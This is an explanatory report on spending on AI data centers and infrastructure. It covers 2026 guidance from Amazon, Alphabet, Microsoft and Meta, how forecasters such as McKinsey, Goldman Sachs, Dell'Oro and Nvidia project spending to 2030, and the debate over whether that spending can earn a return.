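# Projected global capital spending on AI data centers and infrastructure

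## What counts as AI capital spending, and how much has been spent

Capital spending on AI infrastructure is the money companies spend on chips for AI data centers, the buildings that house them, and the equipment that powers and cools them. It began to climb steeply in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the build-out is now compared to those of the railroads and electrification. Four American companies do most of the spending: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta. In late October 2026, they expected to spend $720–740 billion together that year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the 2026 figure at nearly three times the 2024 level. Forecasters expect worldwide spending to total several trillion dollars by about 2030.

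Economists and investors disagree about whether AI will earn enough to repay this spending, and about who will bear the losses if it doesn't. Judging either question requires knowing what the spending figures include, because careful totals for the same year can differ by $200 billion or more.

### What a data center contains, and who pays for it

The core of an AI data center is rows of racks holding servers built around accelerators, chips that perform the parallel calculations AI models need. Nvidia sells most of these chips, though Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also design their own. The servers also need memory, storage and fast networking. The data center needs a building, cooling equipment, transformers and backup power, plus an off-site substation and sometimes new transmission lines. The industry measures data center size by power capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. In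 *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026), the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce expected the world's data centers to reach about 155 GW in 2026, up 29% in a year.

Alphabet put about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking and 35% into data centers, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of the group's spending (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's split was more even a year earlier, when roughly half of the $34.9 billion it spent in the quarter to September 2025 went to processors and the rest to assets meant to last 15 years or more, including leases on large data center sites (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

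Different companies pay for different parts of a data center. Hyperscalers, companies that run cloud computing or online services from very large data centers, usually buy their own servers. They may construct the building that houses the servers or rent one from a data center developer, who raises money from infrastructure funds and private lenders. Utilities often build the power lines and recover the cost from their customers. AI developers such as OpenAI rent much of their computing, so they often don't own the chips that run their models or the buildings that house them.

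### The accounting terms

Capital spending (capex in company reports) is money spent on assets that last for years, rather than on running costs such as salaries and electricity. A company's guidance is its public forecast of its own spending or revenue. The consensus forecast is the average forecast of the financial analysts who follow the company, and it can differ from guidance. When Amazon raised its 2026 guidance to about $220 billion in the summer, the consensus had been $206.1 billion (S&P Global, 2026).

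The useful life of an asset is how long its owner expects it to be worth using. Alphabet assumes six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centers, though how long AI chips last is disputed. Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. A company that buys $60 billion of servers with a six-year life spends the cash immediately but, in the simplest case, deducts only $10 billion a year from its profit.

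Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending, so it falls as soon as the company pays. A finance lease is a long lease that accounting rules treat much like a purchase. The tenant records an asset and a debt, although little cash changes hands at signing. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy equipment, energy or capacity later, and does not yet count as capital spending.

### How a headline total comes together

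The total for a year depends on which companies an analyst counts, so one total can be higher than another even when actual spending is the same. Analysts usually start with the group of four, and many add Oracle. S&P Global Ratings adds Oracle and SpaceX, according to research described by Gibson (2026) in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. The credit rating agency Moody's adds Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies.

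Companies also differ in how they count leases. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases. Meta's guidance covers capital spending "including principal payments on finance leases" (Meta, 2026), which means the yearly repayments and not the full value of a new lease. A total of the four companies' headline figures therefore mixes different measures. Two July 2026 estimates from the financial data firm FactSet show how much these choices can matter. FactSet (2026) reported analysts' estimates of more than $690 billion for hyperscalers' 2026 fiscal years. The other estimate, which included finance leases and customer prepayments, was nearly $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead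 of Fed Decision* (2026).

Company totals also include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon buys warehouses and delivery equipment, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for the company in the third quarter of 2026. Even cloud spending includes ordinary servers. None of the four companies publishes an exact AI share, so analysts estimate it. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* puts the share at about 75%, or roughly $450 billion of the $600 billion or so it then expected hyperscalers to spend in 2026. Goldman Sachs instead treats nearly all spending above the 2022 level as AI, so its estimated share rises automatically as spending grows.

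It also matters whether a headline figure is annual or cumulative. Fitzgerald's tally puts the four companies' spending at over $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and over $2 trillion since they were founded.

Finally, totals can count the same spending twice. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data center and leases it to Microsoft under a finance lease worth $10 billion. The developer reports capital spending, Microsoft's broader measure includes the lease, and a total that covers both shows $20 billion for one building. Adding chip sales to capital spending can also double-count. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers supplied about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026). Those customers are largely the hyperscalers, whose capital spending already includes the chips.

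### A consistent series

Epoch AI avoids the lease problem by calculating its own totals instead of using the companies' figures. It uses the standard machine-readable tags that companies listed in the United States must attach to items in their financial filings. For Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, Epoch adds the cash paid for property and equipment in each quarter to the value of new finance leases. Where a company does not use the lease tag, Epoch infers the number from related items, such as the change in Meta's stock of leased assets. It also adjusts for timing, because Oracle's fiscal quarters cover different months from the other companies' quarters.

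Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the five companies' total for 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars. Epoch estimates a constant percentage growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly totals from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The estimated rate is 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%, which means spending doubles about every 15 months.

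When Epoch AI excluded leases and counted only cash purchases through the first quarter of 2026, it still found growth of about 70% a year, so lease accounting does not explain the growth. The market research firm Dell'Oro Group (2026), counting only data centers, found that spending by the group of four rose 76% in 2025. The dollar amounts in Epoch's series are less certain than the growth rate. The series leaves out operating leases (ordinary rentals), and its inferred lease figures may be low, so it probably understates what the five companies are adding. It also does not separate AI spending from other capital spending.

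### Spending and guidance through 2026

Extending Epoch's trend gives $770 billion for the five companies in 2026. When Epoch published that number, company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. The companies have since raised their planned spending most of the way to that figure, and perhaps past it if Oracle is included. The group of four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, up 22% on the previous quarter and 84% on a year earlier. The table gives the 2026 guidance he compiled for them, in billions of dollars.

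| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

All of the increase came between January and July. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft's cut reflects that delay, not less willingness to spend. Amazon's $220 billion in the table is cash spending, but Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases, so subtracting the year-to-date total from the guidance does not give an accurate forecast for the fourth quarter.

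The four companies normally update their guidance only with quarterly results, next due early in 2027, but outside estimates have kept changing. On December 1, 2026, Moody's put 2026 capital spending by the four companies, Oracle and CoreWeave at $800 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). If Moody's used the four companies' own guidance, that leaves $60–80 billion for Oracle and CoreWeave.

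### Why the totals for 2026 differ

TrendForce's October forecast for 2026 is much larger, at $957 billion, up 106% on 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). It covers nine companies: the group of four plus Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In August, when the total was $886.7 billion, the five American firms made up nearly 90% of it, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). If that share still held in October, the Chinese companies account for about $100 billion. Adding that to Moody's $800 billion gives roughly $900 billion. The remaining $50 billion or more must come from TrendForce expecting companies to spend above their guidance, or counting more items as capital spending. Its May forecast also exceeded guidance, with AWS alone spending more than $230 billion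 in 2026, when Amazon's guidance for the whole company was about $200 billion.

TrendForce's forecast has also risen sharply in a year. In October 2025, its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for eight companies, excluding ByteDance. By February 2026, the forecast for the same eight had passed $710 billion, according to ITWeb's *Top cloud service providers reach combined $710bn capex* (2026). The change in which companies are counted therefore explains only part of the rise, and any 2026 total should be given with the month of the forecast.

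Dell'Oro instead counts data center spending by all buyers worldwide, whether or not it is for AI. Its total for 2025 was $726 billion, up 57%, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). In June 2026 the firm raised its outlook for 2026 to more than $1 trillion, a level that a year earlier it had not expected until 2029. At the start of 2026, the group of four accounted for nearly $600 billion of the outlook for the year, according to Quinn's *Hyperscalers Push Global Data Centre Capex Toward $1.7 Trillion*. That is less than the companies' guidance because Dell'Oro excludes offices and warehouses. The rest comes from AI developers, smaller cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses. The June outlook came before the companies' July increases, so it may now be too low.

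Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) also arrives at about $1 trillion for 2026, but its estimate is meant to cover AI investment specifically. It starts from the August consensus of $794 billion for the American hyperscalers and subtracts what they spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It then adds the increase in spending since 2022 at other listed companies exposed to AI, in the United States and abroad, and all spending by private AI companies, using figures from press reports. Wherever possible, it removes finance leases, which could duplicate another company's hardware purchases. The total is 0.9% of world GDP, with $581 billion of it in the United States. By this estimate, the $794 billion consensus understates global AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates American AI investment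 by about the same amount.

Goldman ran two cross-checks. One measured how far the actual and forecast profits of companies exposed to the build-out have risen above what analysts projected in 2022. The other tracked the growth of AI investment in official US statistics and used trade data to estimate the rest of the world. Both gave around $1 trillion globally and just under $600 billion in the United States. This is good evidence for the order of magnitude but weaker evidence for the AI share, because the profits check also measures change from 2022 and attributes the rise to AI. The methods agree less well on the cumulative total since 2022, with an average estimate of $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026.

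Goldman's and Dell'Oro's figures match partly by luck. Dell'Oro includes ordinary servers that Goldman tries to exclude, while Goldman's wider list of companies presumably brings in chipmakers' factories, which are not data centers.

### Dearer components

Spending is quantity times price, so part of the growth in these totals buys no extra computing. If the price of a given amount of computing rose by 15%, a company that doubled its budget would get only 74% more. In May 2026 TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion outlook for Microsoft to component costs, or 13%. (That outlook is higher than the figures in the table above. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, and the two may not cover the same twelve months.)

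In a release carried by tedmag's *Global Data Center Capex Projection Passes $1 Trillion*, Dell'Oro analyst Baron Fung said that memory and storage prices had substantially raised the cost of servers and would probably remain a major factor in 2026. He also suspected that some buyers had bought early to avoid further price increases. TrendForce found that some suppliers now want payment in advance, so this year's budgets include money for equipment that arrives later.

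It is hard to say how much of the growth comes from higher prices. According to figures from the research firm IDC, cited by EconoTimes, world server revenue rose 52% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier while the number of servers rose 15.4%, so revenue per server rose by nearly a third. Some of that increase reflects better equipment rather than inflation, because a new AI server does far more work than the machine it replaces. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the quarter to July 2026, which the company attributed mainly to selling more servers and less to higher prices.

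## How the projections to 2030 are made, and why they differ

Company guidance rarely reaches more than a year ahead, so forecasters have based their projections to 2030 on the power capacity AI will need, Nvidia's expected sales, the budgets of different kinds of buyers, and the data centers now under construction. Their figures for annual spending around 2030 range from about $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion. The date of each forecast seems to explain more of that gap than the method does.

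### Capacity multiplied by cost

The consulting firm McKinsey used the simplest method, estimating how much capacity AI data centers would need and then working out what that would cost. In April 2025, its *The cost of compute* estimated that they would need 156 GW in 2030, 125 GW of it added after 2025. It projected that the world would need to spend a cumulative $6.7 trillion on data centers by 2030, $5.2 trillion of it for AI and $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing. About 15% of the AI money would go to land and construction, 25% to power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 60% to chips and other computing hardware.

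McKinsey also gave a low and a high scenario for AI. The last column below divides spending by added capacity.

| Scenario | AI capacity added, 2025–2030 | Cumulative AI capital spending | Spending per added GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
| Central | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

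The way that column falls suggests that it includes more than the price of building a gigawatt. The three totals almost exactly fit a formula of $1.1 trillion regardless of growth, plus about $33 billion for each added gigawatt. The fixed part is most likely the cost of replacing chips in the 31 GW of AI capacity that already existed. If chips last about four years, companies have to replace everything they installed up to 2026 by the end of 2030, so the $33 billion probably includes some replacements too.

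The prices behind the projection are also out of date. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt of data center now costs $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier. At that price, McKinsey's 125 GW would cost $7.5 trillion before any replacements. But new chips do far more computing per gigawatt than older ones, so the same demand for computing might need fewer gigawatts.

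McKinsey did not expect efficiency to save much money, because it thought companies would use the savings to train and experiment more. It noted that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported training costs about 18 times lower than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and running costs about 36 times lower.

### Working outward from chip sales

*Tracking Trillions* (2026), by George Lee and Lucas Greenbaum of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, starts from the chips instead. It takes early March 2026 estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue and works out what else those chips would require. Lee and Greenbaum call the result a scenario framework, not a forecast.

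A simplified version of Lee and Greenbaum's calculation for 2026 starts with about $370 billion of Nvidia revenue. They assume Nvidia gets 75% of all spending on AI computing, which puts that spending at $494 billion. At $80,500 per chip, including its share of the server, that buys about 6.1 million chips, which draw about 18 GW at 3,000 watts each. They assume that 15% of the chips go into existing buildings. The rest need new data centers, which cost $232 billion at $15 million per megawatt, and new power supply, which costs $39 billion at $2,500 per kilowatt. Computing, data centers and power together come to $765 billion for the year.

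Repeating this for each year to 2031 gives a cumulative $7.6 trillion: $5.1 trillion for computing, $2.15 trillion for data centers and $358 billion for power. Most of the gap between this total and McKinsey's $5.2 trillion comes from including 2031, the year with the highest spending. The total through 2030 is about $6.0 trillion.

Lee and Greenbaum name four assumptions that could change the total, but put numbers on only two. They call the useful life of chips the most influential, because shorter lives mean more replacements. But their table shows only its effect on depreciation, which totals $2.2 trillion over the six years if chips last seven years and $4.0 trillion if they last three. Capital spending on chips stays at $5.1 trillion in every case, because the estimate of Nvidia's sales determines it. They believe a different replacement cycle could change the total by hundreds of billions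 of dollars, but they don't model this.

The cost of data centers does change the total. Older cloud facilities cost around $10 million per megawatt, and new AI ones increasingly cost $15–20 million. Raising the assumed cost from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt raises projected data center spending from $1.57 trillion to $2.72 trillion. The projected total of $7.6 trillion then ranges from $7.0 trillion to $8.2 trillion.

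Nvidia's gross margin on data center chips is about 75%, so hyperscalers have a strong reason to design their own. The effect of cheaper chips depends on whether buyers keep the savings or buy more computing. Lee and Greenbaum lean towards the second, and some recent evidence supports them. According to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of Nvidia's November 2026 call, the price of tokens (the units of text that AI models process) had fallen nearly 60% since May, while the volume passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had grown 3.5 times in three months. Nvidia supplied those figures, and one marketplace may not be typical.

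The remaining assumption is about delays in getting power, labor and equipment. Lee and Greenbaum expect delays to postpone spending without reducing it, unless so many projects stall that investors begin to doubt the demand.

A bigger weakness of Lee and Greenbaum's projection is its starting point. In August Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70% for its 2028 fiscal year, which is roughly calendar 2027, while analysts had expected 44% (Fortune, 2026). By November it had raised the forecast to 75%. Nvidia is on course for roughly $424 billion of revenue this fiscal year, so growth of 75% would imply about $690 billion from data centers in 2027, compared with just under $500 billion in Lee and Greenbaum's baseline. With the higher figure, their method would give about $1.4 trillion of AI investment in 2027 instead of $1.0 trillion. That is probably somewhat too high, because part of Nvidia's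 growth comes from higher chip prices, which don't raise the cost of the buildings.

### A supplier's outlook

Nvidia's projection is the largest and the least explained. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in August 2025, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company saw $3–4 trillion "in AI infrastructure spend by the end of the decade." Chief executive Jensen Huang called the figure "fairly sensible for the next five years," starting from $600 billion a year and pointing out that five years remained. Their remarks suggest a cumulative total rather than an annual figure. The trade publication Converge Digest also read it that way, describing a $3–4 trillion buildout "this decade."

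Three months later, on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress described the same $3–4 trillion as an annual figure, and Fortune (2025) reported it that way. She repeated this on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in May. Either Nvidia had always meant an annual rate and expressed it badly, or it raised its outlook severalfold without changing the number.

The scope of the figure is also inconsistent. Kress applied it to AI infrastructure as a whole. On the same call in May, Huang said hyperscalers' spending alone was growing towards $3–4 trillion, with spending by smaller cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses additional to that. He also put hyperscalers' spending at $1 trillion for 2026, but in August Nvidia reported a figure of nearly $800 billion for the top five.

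Nvidia has an interest in a high projection. It expects to receive about $40 billion of the $60 billion that a gigawatt costs with its newest chips. A confident outlook also encourages suppliers to expand, which Huang gave as a reason for publishing a growth forecast a year ahead. Nvidia's view of 2027 is worth taking seriously because it sees orders and supply contracts that outside analysts can't, but that advantage must be much smaller for 2030.

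At $60 billion per gigawatt, $3–4 trillion a year would pay for 50 to 67 GW of data centers annually. All the world's data centers in 2026 total about 155 GW. Some of the money would go to new chips for existing data centers, but the amount of construction would still be very large.

### Counting sites

Some research firms track individual data centers. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, sells a forecast built this way, and Epoch AI follows the largest AI sites. Analysts look for construction in satellite images, then use permits, power contracts and company announcements to estimate each site's capacity and opening date. Multiplying the total capacity due to open each year by a cost per gigawatt gives an estimate of spending.

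At SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus, for example, Nvidia has secured land, power and buildings for computers that OpenAI will use. The first phase is to support 4.25 GW, or about $255 billion at Huang's price per gigawatt. Unlike a model based on Nvidia's revenue, satellite images can show whether the buildings are going up on time.

Site tracking works well for projections a year or two ahead. Beyond that, it is less reliable because construction has not started on many of the data centers that would open in 2030, and developers announce projects they never build. Site tracking can also miss spending on replacement chips. Nvidia expects Portsmouth to go through several generations of chips over 20 years, and each of those purchases could cost about as much as the first without any new construction to photograph.

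### Forecasts for 2027

The forecasts for 2027 are closer together after allowing for the number of companies they cover. For the group of four, the investment bank Jefferies put the consensus at $1.04 trillion in early November, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That is about 42% above the companies' 2026 guidance. الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs strategists forecast $1.2 trillion in September for the five largest American hyperscalers, against a consensus of $1.1 trillion. A month earlier, Nvidia had cited $1.3 trillion for the top five without explaining the higher figure.

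Moody's expects more than $1 trillion from the group of four plus Oracle and CoreWeave. TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion for its nine American and Chinese companies, a rise of 60%, compared with the 50% it had previously expected, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Part of the increase is inflation in equipment costs, which EconoTimes reported were adding to budgets. Morgan Stanley expects about $1.6 trillion from eight companies, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026), whose headline wrongly gives the number as four.

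These forecasts have already made some longer-range ones outdated. *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (Shah, 2026) reports that in early June Goldman Sachs raised its cumulative forecast for the group of four over fiscal years 2025–2030 from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion. The four companies spent roughly $400 billion in 2025. Adding their guidance for 2026 and the November consensus for 2027 brings the total to about $2.2 trillion, which leaves $3.1 trillion for the last three years, or a little over $1 trillion a year. The June forecast is now consistent with these figures only if spending stops growing after 2027.

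### Annual spending around 2030

Dell'Oro Group forecasts the budgets of each kind of buyer, from the big cloud companies to AI developers, telephone companies and ordinary businesses. Its *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) forecasts that worldwide spending on data centers of all kinds will pass $3 trillion a year by 2030, about half of it from the group of four. The firm's previous forecast, reported by Business Journal Daily, was $1.7 trillion. It attributed the increase to higher company guidance, commodity prices and projections of power capacity.

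The table puts the main projections on an annual basis.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Worldwide spending covered | Annual amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, central scenario | April 2025 | AI data centers | $1.0 trillion (average over five years) |
| Dell'Oro | January 2026 | All data centers | $1.7 trillion in 2030 |
| Lee and Greenbaum | April 2026 | AI chips, data centers and power | $1.6 trillion in 2030 and in 2031 |
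| Nvidia | May 2026 | AI infrastructure | $3–4 trillion by the end of the decade |
| Dell'Oro | July 2026 | All data centers | Over $3 trillion in 2030 |

Between January and July, Dell'Oro revised its forecast by about as much as the gap between Lee and Greenbaum's figure and the bottom of Nvidia's range. Spending would have to grow 32% a year to rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $3 trillion in 2030, and 41% a year to reach $4 trillion. Both rates are well below the 72% that Epoch AI measured for 2023–2025, though even 32% becomes harder to sustain as the sums grow.

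These forecasts share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Dell'Oro raised its forecast partly because hyperscalers raised their guidance. Nvidia cites analysts' forecasts of hyperscaler spending. Lee and Greenbaum use estimates of Nvidia's revenue, which are presumably also based partly on hyperscaler guidance. If the hyperscalers cut their plans, all of these projections would probably fall.

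### How earlier forecasts have done

So far the forecasts have mostly been too low. In November 2025 Nvidia said analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $600 billion in 2026, over $200 billion more than they had expected at the start of 2025. By August 2026 the forecast for the top five was nearly $800 billion. The two groups of companies may not match exactly, but the forecast for 2026 appears to have about doubled in 20 months.

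Dell'Oro's forecasts have risen just as fast. In February 2025, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025) forecast more than $1 trillion in spending by 2029. Six months later, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025) raised the 2029 figure to $1.2 trillion. In January 2026, the firm forecast that worldwide spending would approach $1 trillion that year, according to Business Journal Daily.

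McKinsey's central scenario looks low too. If the five largest hyperscalers spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, in line with the consensus, and then hold spending at the 2027 level through 2030, they would spend $5.2 trillion over the five years. That is as much as McKinsey projected for AI data centers worldwide. Some of the money would go to things other than AI, but the total leaves out 2025 and every other buyer.

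This record is a good reason to doubt the older, lower projections. It is weaker evidence that today's projections will also prove too low, because all the revisions come from a single boom. Forecasters who adjust to company guidance will lag behind spending whether it is rising or falling.

### What could hold spending below the forecasts

Chip supply is the tightest limit for 2027. Nvidia said in August that its customers' plans implied its sales would double, but that it could supply only about 70% growth. It expected shortages to last until at least early 2028. In November it raised the growth figure to 75%, partly because it had found more supply.

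Sites and power matter more for the years after that. Huang said companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years in advance, so much of the capacity for 2029 needs to be under contract by the end of 2027. Lee and Greenbaum list long waits for grid connections, transformers and turbines, and a shortage of specialized workers. Microsoft's lower guidance in October shows that late delivery can reduce a year's spending even when the buyer still wants the capacity.

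However, shortages reduce spending less than they reduce the gigawatts built, because they also raise prices. Nvidia said in August that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would go higher in 2027, and it has raised its own prices, effective early that year. Lee and Greenbaum had expected swings in memory prices to make little difference to the long-run total. If chips are scarce, companies could therefore spend close to what was forecast while building much less than the forecasters expected.

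Companies could also decide to spend less. Dell'Oro Group notes that more efficient servers could offset some of the rising cost of AI, and that ordinary businesses are holding back because they are unsure of the returns. Lenders may also become more cautious. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause, according to 金融界, but the consensus forecast that Jefferies quotes has spending still rising in 2027.

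## Whether the spending can earn a return

Companies will keep spending at the forecast rates only if they expect AI to earn the money back. Nathan and Grimberg's *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?*, published by Goldman Sachs on June 25, 2024, is an early and much-cited debate on this question. At the time, Goldman Sachs expected technology companies, utilities and others to spend about $1 trillion on AI "in coming years." The contributors disagree about whether the spending will earn a return.

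### Covello and his colleagues

Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He argued that earlier technologies succeeded by replacing something expensive with something cheap. Amazon could undercut bookshops from the start because it had no shops to maintain. AI companies, he said, were instead proposing to replace low-wage work with very expensive equipment. His team found that AI could update the data in its company models faster than a person could, but at six times the cost.

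He also doubted that the cost would fall far enough. He said chips became cheaper in the past because competitors such as AMD put pressure on Intel, whereas Nvidia had no serious rival. Even if AI saved companies money, their competitors could make the same savings, so none of them could raise its profit margins.

Kash Rangan, who covers software companies for Goldman, expected computing costs to fall as they had before. A server from Sun Microsystems cost $64,000 in 1997, and within three years cheaper chips and free software could do the same work for a fiftieth of the price. Rangan was not worried that AI still lacked a hugely popular application, because in earlier computing booms the applications had come last. He also thought this boom was safer than the one in the late 1990s because large, profitable companies were leading it.

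Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies, said cloud companies were putting just over 30% of their cloud revenue into capital spending, which he considered normal for a period of heavy investment. That comparison is no longer very reassuring. AWS had $51.1 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. For that to be 30% of its revenue, it would have needed sales of $170 billion, about five times the $33 billion it took in a year earlier.

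### How much work AI could automate

The collection also compares two estimates of what AI could add to the American economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated the effect over ten years in steps:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of the tasks that people do at work.
2. Only 23% of those tasks would be cost-effective to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI would reduce labor costs by 27%, the average from two experiments.
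4. Labor makes up a little over half of the total cost of the work, so the saving across the economy is about 0.66%.
5. Many real tasks are harder to learn than those in the experiments, which lowers the figure to 0.53%.

The result is the increase in total factor productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labor and capital. Acemoglu expected GDP to rise somewhat more, by 0.9%, because automation also encourages investment.

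Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, used a similar approach but assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of all tasks. He estimated that this would raise productivity by 9.2% and that GDP would be 6.1% higher by 2034. The collection presents both as ten-year figures, but the 9.2% is the estimated gain once companies have fully adopted AI. The GDP figures for 2034, 0.9% and 6.1%, are therefore the better comparison.

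Briggs also broke down the gap of 8.7 percentage points between the two productivity estimates. About half, 4.3 points, comes from Acemoglu's assumption that most of the tasks AI could do would cost too much to automate. Another 2.4 points come from new kinds of work, which only Briggs includes. Their disagreement over how many tasks AI can affect at all explains only 0.3 points.

Briggs argued that new technologies usually become much cheaper and that 60% of American workers have occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu replied that technology does not create new work automatically and that the outcome depends on what people invent and how they use it.

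If the whole world gained in the same proportions, Acemoglu's estimate would imply a gain of roughly $1 trillion a year and Briggs' roughly $7 trillion. AI companies would receive only part of that gain. They could also take revenue from existing businesses, for example by selling advertising in a chatbot that would otherwise have gone to a search engine.

### What has changed since 2024

The skeptics' views of what AI can do are now out of date. Covello said in 2024 that AI often produced nonsense even when asked for a basic summary. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the best public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. Acemoglu's 23% also looks dated, because it came from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models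 that now write software.

It is less clear whether automating a task is worth the cost. The price of using AI models has fallen, but customers also use them far more. Covello correctly predicted that Nvidia would keep its pricing power, as its high gross margin shows.

In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a June podcast, Covello said he had underestimated both the technology's progress and how many consumers would use it. He had also expected hyperscalers to cut their spending if their shares did badly, but their shares lagged the market and they spent more. The headline of a May 2026 Fortune article, republished in QOSHE's *‘FOMO has proven a stronger incentive than poor stock performance’* (2026), attributed this to fear of missing out.

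Covello was still at least as skeptical about the economics. Chipmakers had made most of the profits, while many of the companies buying their chips, directly or indirectly, were losing money. He had not seen this in 16 years of covering the industry. He thought the outcome would depend on whether ordinary businesses make or save money by using AI.

George Lee, who co-wrote *Tracking Trillions* and co-hosts the podcast, was more optimistic. He said AI developers had reached in three years a level of revenue that cloud companies took 15 to 17 years to reach. But he agreed that taking over existing sources of profit would not be enough to repay the $7–8 trillion he expected companies to spend, so AI would have to create new kinds of business.

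### How much revenue the spending requires

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, devised the best-known calculation of how much AI companies need to earn. In June 2024, Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* started from Nvidia's expected annual revenue, then about $150 billion. Cahn doubled it to $300 billion to cover the other costs of a data center, then doubled it again to $600 billion so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. By July 2026 the figure had reached $1.5 trillion, according to Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026).

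Cahn's formula would give an even higher figure today, about $1.7 trillion. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, or $430 billion at an annual rate, and the formula doubles that twice. Cahn has not published this updated figure himself.

Cahn says the $1.7 trillion is the revenue that one year's spending must generate over the life of the equipment. People often mistake it for an annual requirement, as Dubach does in *AI Capex Arms Race*. If the equipment lasts five years, the requirement is about $340 billion a year. However, the next year's purchases will need revenue of their own. If spending stayed at today's level for five years, companies would be using five years' worth of equipment at once and would need a total of $1.7 trillion a year.

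The two doublings are rough. Nvidia estimates that it receives about two-thirds of the cost of a data center, which suggests multiplying by 1.5 instead of 2 to account for the other costs. That would lower the total to $1.3 trillion. But the formula leaves out data centers that use chips designed by Google or Amazon, so Cahn expects it to increasingly understate the requirement.

Other estimates use different methods, and only some of them give an annual figure.

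| Estimate | Date | Spending covered | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | September 2025 | AI computing worldwide | $2 trillion a year by 2030 |
| JPMorgan | November 2025 | AI investment through 2030 | $650 billion a year, indefinitely |
| Cahn | July 2026 | One year of AI data center spending | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life |
| Bernstein and Cummings | September 2026 | Hyperscalers' AI infrastructure | $13–18 trillion over ten years |
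| Bain | September 2026 | AI infrastructure worldwide | $6 trillion a year by 2031 |

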